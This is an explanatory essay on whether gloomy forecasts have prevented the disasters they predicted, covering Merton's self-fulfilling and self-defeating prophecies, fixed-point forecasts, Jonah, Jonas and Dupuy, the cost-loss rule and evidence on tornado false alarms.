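# Whether pessimism about the future has driven people to act and so improved outcomes

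## The claim and the terms it needs

Many predicted famines, wars and epidemics never happen, or turn out much milder than forecast. Sometimes the forecaster misjudged the danger. But sometimes, perhaps, the danger was real and people who heard the forecast acted in time to prevent or lessen it. Defenders of pessimism rely on this possibility when they argue that gloomy predictions have made the world better. The dispute is over how often this happens and how anyone could tell.

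The strong form of the argument is that predictions of doom fail because they prompt the actions that avert the doom. The weak form is that at least some have failed for this reason. One well-documented case is enough to establish the weak form. The strong form is a general explanation of why such predictions fail, so a long run of cases in which the forecaster was simply wrong would refute it.

Florence Gaub, who directs the research division of the NATO Defence College in Rome, states the strong form of the claim in *How fear for the future can help build a better one* (World Economic Forum, October 2025). She lists writers who announced decline or exhaustion, including Oswald Spengler in 1918, Arnold Toynbee in the late 1940s and Daniel Bell in the 1960s, and observes that a burst of invention and political progress followed each of them. She explains that "their fears stimulate actions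 that have the opposite effect". Her other examples are Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, the 1970s films about pollution and a thinning ozone layer, and NATO's decades of preparation for a Soviet attack.

These examples support less than Gaub concludes from them. Antibiotics and television came after Spengler's book, but she names nobody who worked on either because of it. She writes that Ehrlich assumed no technological or social progress, and that both kinds of progress kept his scenario from coming true. Unless fear of famine produced that progress, his forecast failed because he got the trend wrong, which is a rival explanation to hers. On NATO, the same peace would have followed if Soviet leaders had never meant to attack. Gaub also grants that optimists tend to achieve better results, and that fear moves people when it comes with a message of efficacy, meaning that an available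 action works and that they are able to take it. Those concessions bring her much closer to the weak form of the claim.

### Four links

For a forecast to have prevented a disaster, four things must be true.

1. Someone made the forecast before the harm was due.
2. People in a position to do something believed it.
3. They acted because of it.
4. Their action changed the outcome.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. People sometimes remove a danger that nobody predicted, as a side effect of doing something else. Sometimes a forecast exists but no action follows. On the World Economic Forum's *Florence Gaub* page, Gaub recalls that experts had warned of a pandemic for years, yet policymakers had still not taken the necessary precautions by March 2020. (Those policymakers may have disbelieved the experts, or believed them and done nothing, and the remedy would differ.) People may also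 act after a forecast but for other reasons. For example, a farmer may plant a better seed because it is more profitable, or a city may clean its air because voters can already see the smog. Finally, an action can be useless, too late, or directed at a harm that was never going to happen.

The word "because" in the third link and the word "changed" in the fourth each call for a different counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had something been absent. Testing the third link means asking whether people would have acted without the warning, and testing the fourth means asking whether the harm would have come without the action. A treaty might save many lives even if the most prominent warnings of its time played no part in bringing it about.

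It also matters that a chain of likely steps may, as a whole, be only about as likely as not. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone has already made a forecast, and that belief, action and effect each have a 0.8 probability of following, given the step before. The probability that all three follow is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

### Temperament, forecast and warning

"Pessimism" can mean a gloomy temperament, a pessimistic forecast or a warning. Gaub thinks that whether someone looks at the future with desire or fear depends more on personality than on intellect or knowledge, and that the feeling has little predictive value. A pessimistic forecast is a stated expectation that a future outcome will be bad, which other people can check. A warning is a forecast of harm that someone addresses to people who could prevent it, to persuade them to do so.

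One of these often occurs without the others. A cheerful engineer can forecast that a bridge will collapse, and someone who is gloomy about everything may never predict anything definite. A doctor who tells a smoker what another twenty years of cigarettes would do may fully expect the patient to quit, and so gives a warning without being pessimistic about the patient. The four-link chain starts from a forecast, so evidence that worriers live more or less carefully than other people does not by itself bear on it.

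### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The philosopher Karl Popper separated conditional predictions, of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, of the form "Y will take place". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that natural science deals mostly in the conditional kind. Astronomers can predict eclipses outright because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold, and because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent. Society has none of these properties, and Popper added that history depends partly on what people will come to know, which nobody can know in advance. A forecaster who projects a famine from present farming methods therefore can't account for what people will later learn about farming.

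A conditional forecast of disaster usually has the form "if people do not take action A, harm H will follow". An unconditional forecast is that H will follow whatever people do. If people take action A and it prevents H, the unconditional forecast was false, but the conditional one was not, because its condition was never met.

The forecast has not been proved right, though. "If nobody acts, H will follow" can be tested directly only if nobody acts. The forecast is then supported if the harm comes and refuted if it does not. Once people have acted, it can no longer be tested this way, so the condition protects the forecaster from refutation whether the warning was sound or groundless.

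An unconditional forecast is also a poor warning because it gives people no reason to prevent anything. Philosophers of religion met this problem with God's foreknowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prophecy* cites William Hasker's remark that once God knows something will happen, it is "too late" to bring it about or to stop it. To steer events, God would also need to know what would happen in various circumstances. The same is true of human forecasters, because if the harm is coming whatever anyone does, people can at most brace for it. So a warning has to be conditional in meaning, even when the speaker leaves the condition out.

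### Jonah at Nineveh

The biblical story of Jonah is an old example of such an omission, and it contains all four links in seven verses. Jonah walks a day's journey into Nineveh and calls out, in the Wartburg Project's translation (*Jonah 3*), "Forty more days and Nineveh is going to be overthrown!" The people believe God, fast and put on sackcloth. Their king orders the animals to do the same, tells everyone to give up violence, and wonders aloud whether God might relent. God sees what they have done and spares the city.

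The Asbury Bible Commentary's *III. Message And Response (2:10-3:10)* points out that Jonah's prophecy has no conditional clauses and no loopholes. Taken literally, it was false, because Nineveh was spared. Jonah is so upset that he asks to die. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?*, an essay on the book's composition, attributes his distress to the public respect a prophet loses when the doom he threatened does not come.

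A more generous reading is that Jonah's prophecy was conditional from the start. In *Making Sense of Prophecy*, the biblical scholar Robert Chisholm (2007) argues that many prophecies are unconditional in wording but conditional in function. He calls such speech "dynamic", meaning that the speaker intends it to change the hearers, so a prediction of judgment is "designed to prevent" its own fulfilment. His main text is Jeremiah 18, in which God says he will spare a threatened nation if it repents and withhold a promised good from a nation that turns bad. Jonah's forty days' notice also suggests that his hearers could do something to avert the judgment.

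In Chisholm's other case, the prophet Micah announced that Jerusalem would fall, King Hezekiah repented, and the city survived the Assyrians. The Babylonians later destroyed it, and Chisholm says this happened because the sins Micah had denounced had returned. Theology aside, people who have averted a danger may have to keep averting it.

This way of reading is risky, because if one may add an unspoken condition to any prediction after it fails, no prediction ever fails. Chisholm writes for readers who hold that Scripture does not err, and for them an implicit condition solves the problem of prophecies that did not come true. But he also has evidence from the text. Jeremiah 34 sets two incompatible futures before King Zedekiah without any "if", and Jeremiah 38 puts the same options to him as explicit conditionals. It is fair to ask of modern forecasters too whether they stated the condition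 somewhere before anyone knew the outcome.

Even in the story of Nineveh, it is unclear what saved the city. In the last verse of the Book of Jonah, God says he pities its more than 120,000 people who cannot tell their right hand from their left, and their livestock. He does not mention repentance. The medieval commentator Isaac Abravanel found this strange. Michael Fishbane answers that repentance only made mercy possible and that pity decided the matter, while *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?* proposes that an editor added the repentance to an older, comic tale. These readers disagree about the cause even though they have the whole story, including God's stated motive, and historians of real disasters have much less evidence.

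### Why an averted danger looks like no danger

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation leaves little damage, so the danger looks small in hindsight. If health officials contain an outbreak early, there are no mass deaths, and so no obvious evidence that the money was well spent. Similarly, people who live behind a levee come to think the land is safe from floods, and they build on the floodplain.

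The paradox is easy to overuse. It explains how a real danger can come to look small. It gives no reason to think that any particular danger that looks small was real. Some warnings are false alarms, warnings of a harm that would not have occurred even without action, and those also end quietly. Four histories can follow a warning:

| | People acted | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | No disaster: the action averted it | Disaster |
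| **The danger was not real** | No disaster: it was never coming | No disaster: it was never coming |

Three of the four histories end without a disaster. Where people did nothing, the outcome shows whether the warning was sound. Where people acted, both histories look the same from outside: there was a warning, people went to some trouble, and nothing much happened. (The table assumes that the action worked. If it fails, the disaster arrives anyway, and nobody doubts that the danger was real.)

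A little probability makes this more exact. Consider a case in which people acted. Let *p* be the probability, before the outcome, that the danger was real, and let *e* be the probability that the action would stop a real danger. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the danger was real is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*).

If the action was certain to work, *e* is 1 and the probability stays at *p*, so the quiet outcome is not evidence either way. If *p* and *e* are both one half, the probability falls to one third. It can never rise above *p*, so a quiet outcome is never evidence that the warning was right. If the action was likely to work, a quiet outcome is also only weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because the probability hardly falls.

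When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have averted it, or it may never have been coming. Telling which requires further evidence, such as what happened in a country that did not prepare, a model of the world without the action, a record of why officials decided as they did, or an experiment on whether frightening forecasts make people act. The following sections look for such evidence.

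### Existential risk

Some forecasts concern disasters from which there would be no recovery. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses Toby Ord's later definition, a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

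Both definitions cover more than extinction, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only a premature end could count as a catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings took our place. And some outcomes seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a climate that permanently supports far fewer people. Greaves leaves several questions open, including whether to measure the loss by what actually happens or by what one could expect beforehand. Some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be very bad. In the argument about pessimism, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's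 prospects.

Forecasts of such catastrophes are especially hard to place in the table. If the danger of extinction was real and people did not act, nobody would remain to record it. If the danger is a permanent tyranny, people living shortly after the takeover could not be certain that the tyranny was permanent, as Greaves notes, so they could not be sure that the forecast had come true.

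## How a forecast can prevent or bring about what it forecasts

A prediction about human affairs can help bring about or prevent the outcome it predicts. The American sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this by contrasting a bank failure with the return of Halley's comet. Depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail may withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely, whereas predicting the comet's return has no effect on its orbit.

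In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, Merton pointed out that public predictions often fail because people's knowledge of them changes the situation. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate in ever fewer hands while the masses grew more miserable. Socialists spread the message, and workers organised and bargained collectively, which slowed the developments Marx had forecast. A forecast that causes people to stop it from coming true is called a self-defeating prophecy.

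If Merton was right, Marx's pessimism helped workers. But Merton offered the case as an illustration, and establishing it would require showing what would have happened without Marx's predictions. Rising productivity might have lifted wages anyway.

Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. A bank lends out much of its deposits, so it can't repay all its depositors at once, however good its loans are. Depositors who expect others to withdraw therefore do best to withdraw first. The queue grows, more people notice it, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He added that the prophet will then cite what happened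 as proof of having been right all along.

Other writers have since rediscovered the idea under new names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists several of these names, including Popper's "Oedipus effect". Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start is hard to apply to forecasts stated as probabilities, because a bank with a 20% chance of failing is neither certain to survive nor certain to fail. It is simpler to call any forecast self-fulfilling if it causes actions that make it come true.

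### Can a published forecast be right?

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can be right by more than luck, even if publishing it changes the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls in the other paper.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the argument they shared. Suppliers decide how much to bring to market partly by the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast. The actual outcome, *p*, is therefore some function of the forecast, *P*, written *p* = *R*(*P*). A published forecast is correct if it equals the outcome it leads to, so that *R*(*P*) = *P*. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer shows that one must exist if the quantities stay within bounds and the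 outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps.

When a forecaster announces a single probability and the actual risk changes smoothly with the announcement, at least one announcement will match the risk that results from it. If the forecaster announces 0%, the actual risk cannot be lower than that, and if the forecaster announces 100%, it cannot be higher. The two must therefore be equal at some announcement from 0% to 100%.

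In an invented example, a town faces a 60% risk of a disastrous flood if nobody acts. People put more work into the defences when the announced risk is higher, so announcing a probability *p* lowers the risk to 0.6(1 − *p*).

| Announced risk | Actual risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 24% | 45.6% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the risk is 60% without action, and announcing a risk of *p* changes it to 0.6(1 − *p*), a forecaster who announces 60% lowers the risk to 24% and looks badly wrong. The announcement is accurate only if *p* = 0.6(1 − *p*), which gives 1.6*p* = 0.6, so *p* = 0.375, or 37.5%.

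Announcing 37.5% still cuts the original risk by more than a third, so a warning can help and also be accurate. A forecaster who foresees the reaction can include it in the forecast. People who defend failed predictions by saying that the failure was the benefit overlook this possibility.

In this example, the accurate announcement leaves more risk than several inaccurate ones, and announcing certain disaster would remove the risk entirely, as long as people kept believing such announcements. A conditional forecast partly avoids this conflict between accuracy and reducing risk, because "The risk is 60% unless people strengthen the defences" remains true even if people respond and bring the risk down to 24%.

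### When no accurate announcement exists

The result depends on the town's response having no jumps. Suppose the same town does nothing when the announced risk is below 50%, so the actual risk stays at 60%. When the announced risk is 50% or more, the town carries out a full programme of works, which cuts the actual risk to 10%. Every announcement is then wrong, even if the forecaster knows the river, the defences and the townspeople perfectly.

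Jumps are more likely where one authority takes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to evacuate a city. If thousands of households each have their own threshold, spread fairly evenly, the total response will be close to smooth even though each household either acts or does not. (It will never be perfectly smooth, because households come in whole numbers, but a forecast can then be right to within a rounding error.)

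In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found another obstacle besides jumps in behaviour: even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg remained more hopeful, and in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) he restated the finding that, for most self-defeating predictions of social events, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

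To find that prediction in practice, Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement, and each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the flood example, if the announcement had only half its former effect, the risk would be 0.6(1 − 0.5*p*). A forecaster who still announced 37.5% would be wrong, because the actual risk would be about 49%, and the accurate announcement would be about 46%.

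If the same situation keeps recurring, a forecaster might find a forecast that stays accurate once announced by trial and error. A forecaster who announces 60% and sees 24% would next announce 24% and see 45.6%, then announce 45.6% and see about 33%. The errors shrink each time because a one-point change in the announcement moves the risk by only 0.6 of a point. If it moved the risk by more than a point, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

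Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they train a model on data that its own use will alter. For example, a model that predicts traffic may lead drivers to take other roads. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues analyzed the problem in general terms in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that arise while people are using it. Such a model is again a fixed point. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest errors overall, since a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict.

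None of this helps much with a catastrophe that can happen only once, because the forecaster gets no second chance to learn how people react.

### Forecasts that raise the risk

A self-fulfilling forecast raises the risk it describes instead of lowering it. Suppose a bank has a 20% risk of failing if nobody announces a forecast, and announcing a probability *p* raises the risk to 0.2(1 + 2*p*). Announcing 60% raises it to 44%. A forecast is accurate if it equals the risk that results from announcing it, so *p* = 0.2 + 0.4*p*, which gives about 33%.

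A forecaster who announces a 33% risk will be perfectly accurate, but the announcement will also have raised the risk by about 13 percentage points. An accurate forecast can therefore still do harm.

If people's reaction changes abruptly at some level of announced risk, more than one announcement can be accurate. Suppose depositors stay calm when the announced risk of a bank failing is below 50%, and the actual risk is then 5%. If the announced risk is 50% or more, they run, and the actual risk is 90%. Announcing either 5% or 90% would then be accurate. Evidence about the bank's loans doesn't determine which of these risks the bank will face, so a forecaster whom everyone believes in effect chooses between them. In the flood example, the same kind of threshold meant that no announcement could be accurate.

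Bank runs are the clearest case, but Merton gave others. When people in two countries believe that war between them is "inevitable", each government answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring it about. He also described a student so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then fails. Resignation works in much the same way, since people who think nothing can help will not try anything.

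### What decides the direction

A forecast of harm can lead to prevention only if some action would reduce the harm and people believe that it would. The student in Merton's example could have studied, but he didn't believe it would help. In other cases, there may be no effective action to take. The physicist Didier Sornette argues in *Critical Market Crashes* that stock prices contain signs of an approaching crash. He thinks that even if traders learned to read the signs and acted on them, crashes would probably still happen, because a market that has become unstable enough can collapse after almost any small disturbance. This conjecture from his theory of markets illustrates the difference between saving oneself and preventing the harm, since a trader who sells in time escapes the crash without making it less likely.

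Even people who fully believe a warning may do nothing if they have to pay for a benefit that goes to everyone, which economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and each $100 contribution to a levee reduces the town's expected flood damage by $300. If every household contributes, each pays $100 and avoids $300 of expected damage. But a household deciding on its own gets back only its share of the $300 its contribution saves, which is 30 cents. Each household therefore does better to let the others pay, so nobody builds the levee. A more frightening forecast may not help, because even if each contribution prevented ten times as much damage, a household would get back only $3 for its $100.

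Taxes are the usual solution, because they make everyone pay. Conscience can also lead people to contribute. In Palacio-Vera's model, people contribute when the guilt or shame of not contributing outweighs the money they would save, and they differ in what triggers that guilt. "Hermits" contribute when they expect few others to, because they think the common good is in danger, while "trackers" contribute only when they expect others to.

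Suppose an official tells the town that the levee will fail because too few households are contributing. The hermits conclude that their money is needed and pay, which makes the levee less likely to fail, while the trackers hear that few others are paying and keep their money, which makes it more likely to fail. Whether the forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how many there are of each. Palacio-Vera's own examples are traffic jams, where drivers avoid roads they expect others to use, and bank runs, where depositors do what they expect others to do. The model is theoretical and gives no estimate of how common either type is.

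A public forecast can have more effect than the same belief held privately, because it helps people coordinate. A thousand people may each suspect that a dam is unsafe and say nothing, since none of them knows that the others are worried. Once an engineer publishes a warning, they all know that the others know, and they can act together. But a public rumour about a bank has the same effect on its depositors, so easier coordination strengthens a response whether or not it is helpful.

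Finally, the response to a forecast may protect people or may provoke the danger. A town can build a flood wall without making the river rise. But a government that acquires weapons only for defence may well prompt a rival to arm, and depositors who withdraw their money protect themselves but weaken the bank for everyone else. Arming and withdrawing money seem sensible to those who do them, so telling everyone to be prudent will not prevent the harm.

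Institutions can change what it is prudent to do. Insured depositors who hear a rumour about their bank have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, because they will get it back even if the rumour is true. Merton reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after Congress set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance probably did not cause the whole fall, since the other laws came in over the same period and many of the weakest banks had already closed. But the size of the fall fits Merton's claim that fears fulfil themselves only where nobody has built institutions to prevent it.

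### Telling the directions apart in data

Suppose a forecaster announces a 60% risk of harm in each of 1,000 similar towns, and 240 of them are harmed. The forecaster may have exaggerated a risk that was 24% all along, or the risk may have been 60% and the warning prevented 360 disasters. If the forecaster instead announces 33% and about 333 towns are harmed, the forecaster may have estimated the existing risk correctly, or the risk may have been 20% until the announcement raised it. Data from more towns would not show which explanation is right, because both explanations in each case predict the same figures.

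Withholding the forecast from a random half of the towns would help show whether the warnings prevented harm. If 60% of the unwarned towns and 24% of the warned ones were harmed, the warnings worked, but if the figure was 24% for both groups, they made no difference. Forecasters of wars and epidemics can rarely run such a test.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) discusses this difficulty in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a public probability. On the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance, but Leave won. That October, the major forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of winning the American presidency, but she lost. The high probabilities may have affected the results by making the favourites' supporters complacent and alarming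 their opponents into voting. It is also possible that the forecasts were wrong, or that they were sound and the unlikely result happened, as it does one time in four with a sound 75% forecast. Nechepurenko concludes that separating forecast error from feedback, the forecast's effect on the outcome, requires a counterfactual, which observational data do not contain, and that nobody can observe beforehand which direction the feedback will take.

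The same difficulty arises when the predicted event happens. The market probability that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to around 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Donors and party leaders could see both the price and the debate, and Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence can't show whether the market hastened the decision. The paper proposes an index of how likely a price movement is to influence behaviour, which combines how long the movement lasts, how much traders agree and how many of them are behind it. The index values for three events in 2024 are rough estimates, with no measure of behaviour to check them against. Even a high value wouldn't show whether the price movement made the event more or less likely.

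Research on elections has not settled which way a forecast moves voters either. A bandwagon effect moves them towards the leading party, and an underdog effect moves them towards the one that is behind. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that it is still disputed which effect is normal, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to polls or to actual results. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. If the effects have separate causes, one poll can produce both at once, and a small net change in the vote may be the result of two larger changes in opposite directions.

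In medicine, the effect of a forecast is sometimes easier to trace, because records show how doctors treated patients before they had a prediction model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model appears to separate short survivors from long survivors better than before.

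Improved accuracy can therefore be a sign of harm, and reduced accuracy a sign of benefit, depending on how doctors treated patients before they used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors used to treat no one and now treat the patients whom the model puts at high risk of a heart attack, a decline in the model's ability to predict who will have one means that the treatment is working. If they used to treat everyone and have stopped treating the low-risk patients, the same loss of accuracy means that those patients are having heart attacks that treatment would have prevented.

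The paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so after doctors begin to act on it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In the flood example, a forecast of 60% that was right before publication and is still right afterwards cannot have reduced the risk.

Sometimes people abandon the belief or practice that was producing the harm, which allows something closer to an experiment. Merton describes white trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, and so seemed to confirm the charge. In industries where unions later admitted them, Merton reports, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Employment conditions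 also changed over those decades, so admission may not account for all of the decline. But if Black workers had been strikebreakers by inclination, as the unionists believed, admitting them should have made little difference.

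## Whether it is wise to lean towards the worse forecast

Officials who hear a warning have to decide what to do before anyone can know whether it is sound, and they often have a reassuring forecast from someone who seems just as competent. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that when the stakes are high enough, they should act on the worse forecast even if the two are equally credible.

### Jonas and the bad prognosis

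Jonas made this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He started from the premise that modern technology can have worldwide and irreversible effects that nobody can predict well. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas concluded that such high stakes and weak forecasts together justify a "pragmatic rule" of giving the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss.

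The rule rests on the moral axiom that nobody may stake the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole on the outcome of an action. Dinneen notes that Jonas offers no proof of the duty not to risk humanity's future. So someone who thinks a great enough benefit would justify a tiny risk of extinction disagrees with Jonas's starting point, and Jonas has little to say to change their mind.

Jonas's rule is about how to act, and people can follow it without believing that the worse forecast is more likely. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) illustrates this with a doctor treating moderate acne. One drug will certainly relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably turn out better, but no sensible doctor would prescribe it. Jonas also restricted his rule to "well-grounded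 possibilities" of disaster, as distinct from fearful fantasies.

Jonas also thought that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, because they know what they don't want sooner than what they want. He called this the "heuristics of fear". People naturally fear their own violent death, but hardly anyone feels that way about strangers born centuries from now, so Jonas thought we have a duty to cultivate the feeling. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that this duty involves more than fear being useful. If so, evidence that fear motivates people badly would not refute the duty, although it would be a good reason not to use fear as a tool of policy.

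Jonas expected people to mock prophets whose predicted disasters did not happen. In a passage that Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Jonas replied that such prophecies are made to avert what they foretell, so mocking the alarmists afterwards would be very unjust. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote. The word "may" is important because the absence of a disaster is never evidence that a warning was right. Jonas's reply is therefore a reason to look into the case before mocking anyone, but it doesn't show that any particular alarmist deserves credit.

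Some critics accuse Jonas of favouring an ecological dictatorship, because he wrote that a benign tyranny and a "noble lie" might become necessary to stop an ecological crisis. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these passages are warnings, meant to persuade readers to change willingly before someone forces them to. This reading may be fair, but if readers suspect that a forecaster is frightening them for their own good, they have a reason to discount the forecast.

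### Dupuy's fixed future

Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, begins with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of warning about a flood that nobody takes seriously, dresses in mourning and tells a curious crowd that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when the catastrophe happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

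In Dupuy's view, people often fail to act on a danger because they can't believe what they already know, and more research won't change that. He thinks an ordinary warning makes this worse because it describes only one possible future, much as a radio traffic report describes jams so that drivers will avoid them. People can easily put a catastrophe out of mind when it is only a possibility. Dupuy therefore asks them to regard it as a fixed part of the future and to look back on it, as Noah did, as if it had already happened. He calls this "enlightened doomsaying".

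Dupuy accepts that prevention makes no sense if the future is as settled as the past. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes him naming this problem after both the prophet Jonah and Hans Jonas, because each had to speak of a doom as inevitable to stop it. Dupuy's solution relies on how people think about tragedy. Once a terrible accident has happened, it seems to have been inevitable, but beforehand it isn't. He wants people to imagine themselves after the catastrophe and see it as both necessary and improbable.

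A new theory of time may not be needed for this, because a conditional forecast already solves the logical problem. "The flood will certainly drown everyone unless we build an ark" is definite, and people can still learn from it what to do. The case for a new theory then rests on the psychological claim that people disregard any forecast with an "unless" in it, which Dupuy supports with parables and historical examples but no measurements.

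In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), a book about nuclear war, Dupuy argues that once a major catastrophe appears possible, one must assume that it will occur. This assumption might hold people's attention, but it is a poor way to decide how much to spend on prevention, because people who treated every possible catastrophe as certain would spend as much on a remote danger as on a likely one of the same size.

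### The cost-loss rule

A rule from decision theory takes the probability of a loss into account. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p* if nobody acts. Acting costs *C* whatever happens, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Rendall's example of house insurance, adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman, shows how considering the worse forecast can change which choice is best. The insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire, so it is worth buying if the yearly risk is above 0.04%. One adviser puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, and you give the first a 60% chance of being right and the second a 40% chance. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046, or 0.046%. The insurance is therefore worth buying, even though the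 adviser you trust more puts the risk far below the threshold.

The researcher Katja Grace has applied this reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. Suppose losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering an alarm. The villagers then break even if one alarm in 100 is real, so they should tolerate up to 99 false alarms per real one. If losing the flock is only five times as bad as answering an alarm, they should tolerate no more than four.

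| Cost of answering an alarm | Lowest probability worth acting on | False alarms worth tolerating per real wolf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 5 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 50 | 50% | 1 |

If a precaution works only half the time, its expected saving halves and the threshold for taking it doubles. With a cost of 20, the villagers should then get up only if the chance of a wolf is at least 40%.

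The boy in the original fable was lying, but Grace argues that an honest lookout would also raise mostly false alarms, because a danger can be worth acting on while it is still unlikely. How far a long run of false alarms should lower our trust in the lookout is a separate question. An alarm may also be worth raising for one person but not worth answering for another. If responding would use up 1% of what the shepherd has at stake and 10% of what his neighbours have at stake, he should tolerate 99 false alarms for every real one, and they should tolerate nine. After 19 false alarms, he may therefore sincerely raise another that they sensibly ignore.

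The cost-loss rule compares averages, which can mislead when losses compound. Suppose a farming household gambles on a crop that raises its wealth by 50% in a good year and cuts it by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its wealth rises by 5% a year on average. But one good year and one bad year leave it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so a household that keeps gambling will probably be ruined. According to Stanford, the researcher Jones argues that evolution should therefore have left people inclined to overestimate rare bad outcomes, since good years can't make up for a single lethal one. This argument supports Jonas's caution about irreversible losses, but not about losses that people can recover from.

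### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The only harm from a false alarm considered so far is the wasted trip up the hill. False alarms do more harm if they also make people ignore later warnings. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good place to look for this effect, because about three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that struck places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of local warnings that no tornado followed. They used a regression to hold other influences on casualties constant, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a common measure of how much places differ, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also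 estimated that the fall in the national ratio between 1986 and 2004 had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

Surveys of residents have given less clear results. One found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict what people thought the ratio was, but did predict how they responded to warnings. After four later surveys, with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern states, the researchers concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and some may not count a warning as false if the tornado touched down a few miles away.

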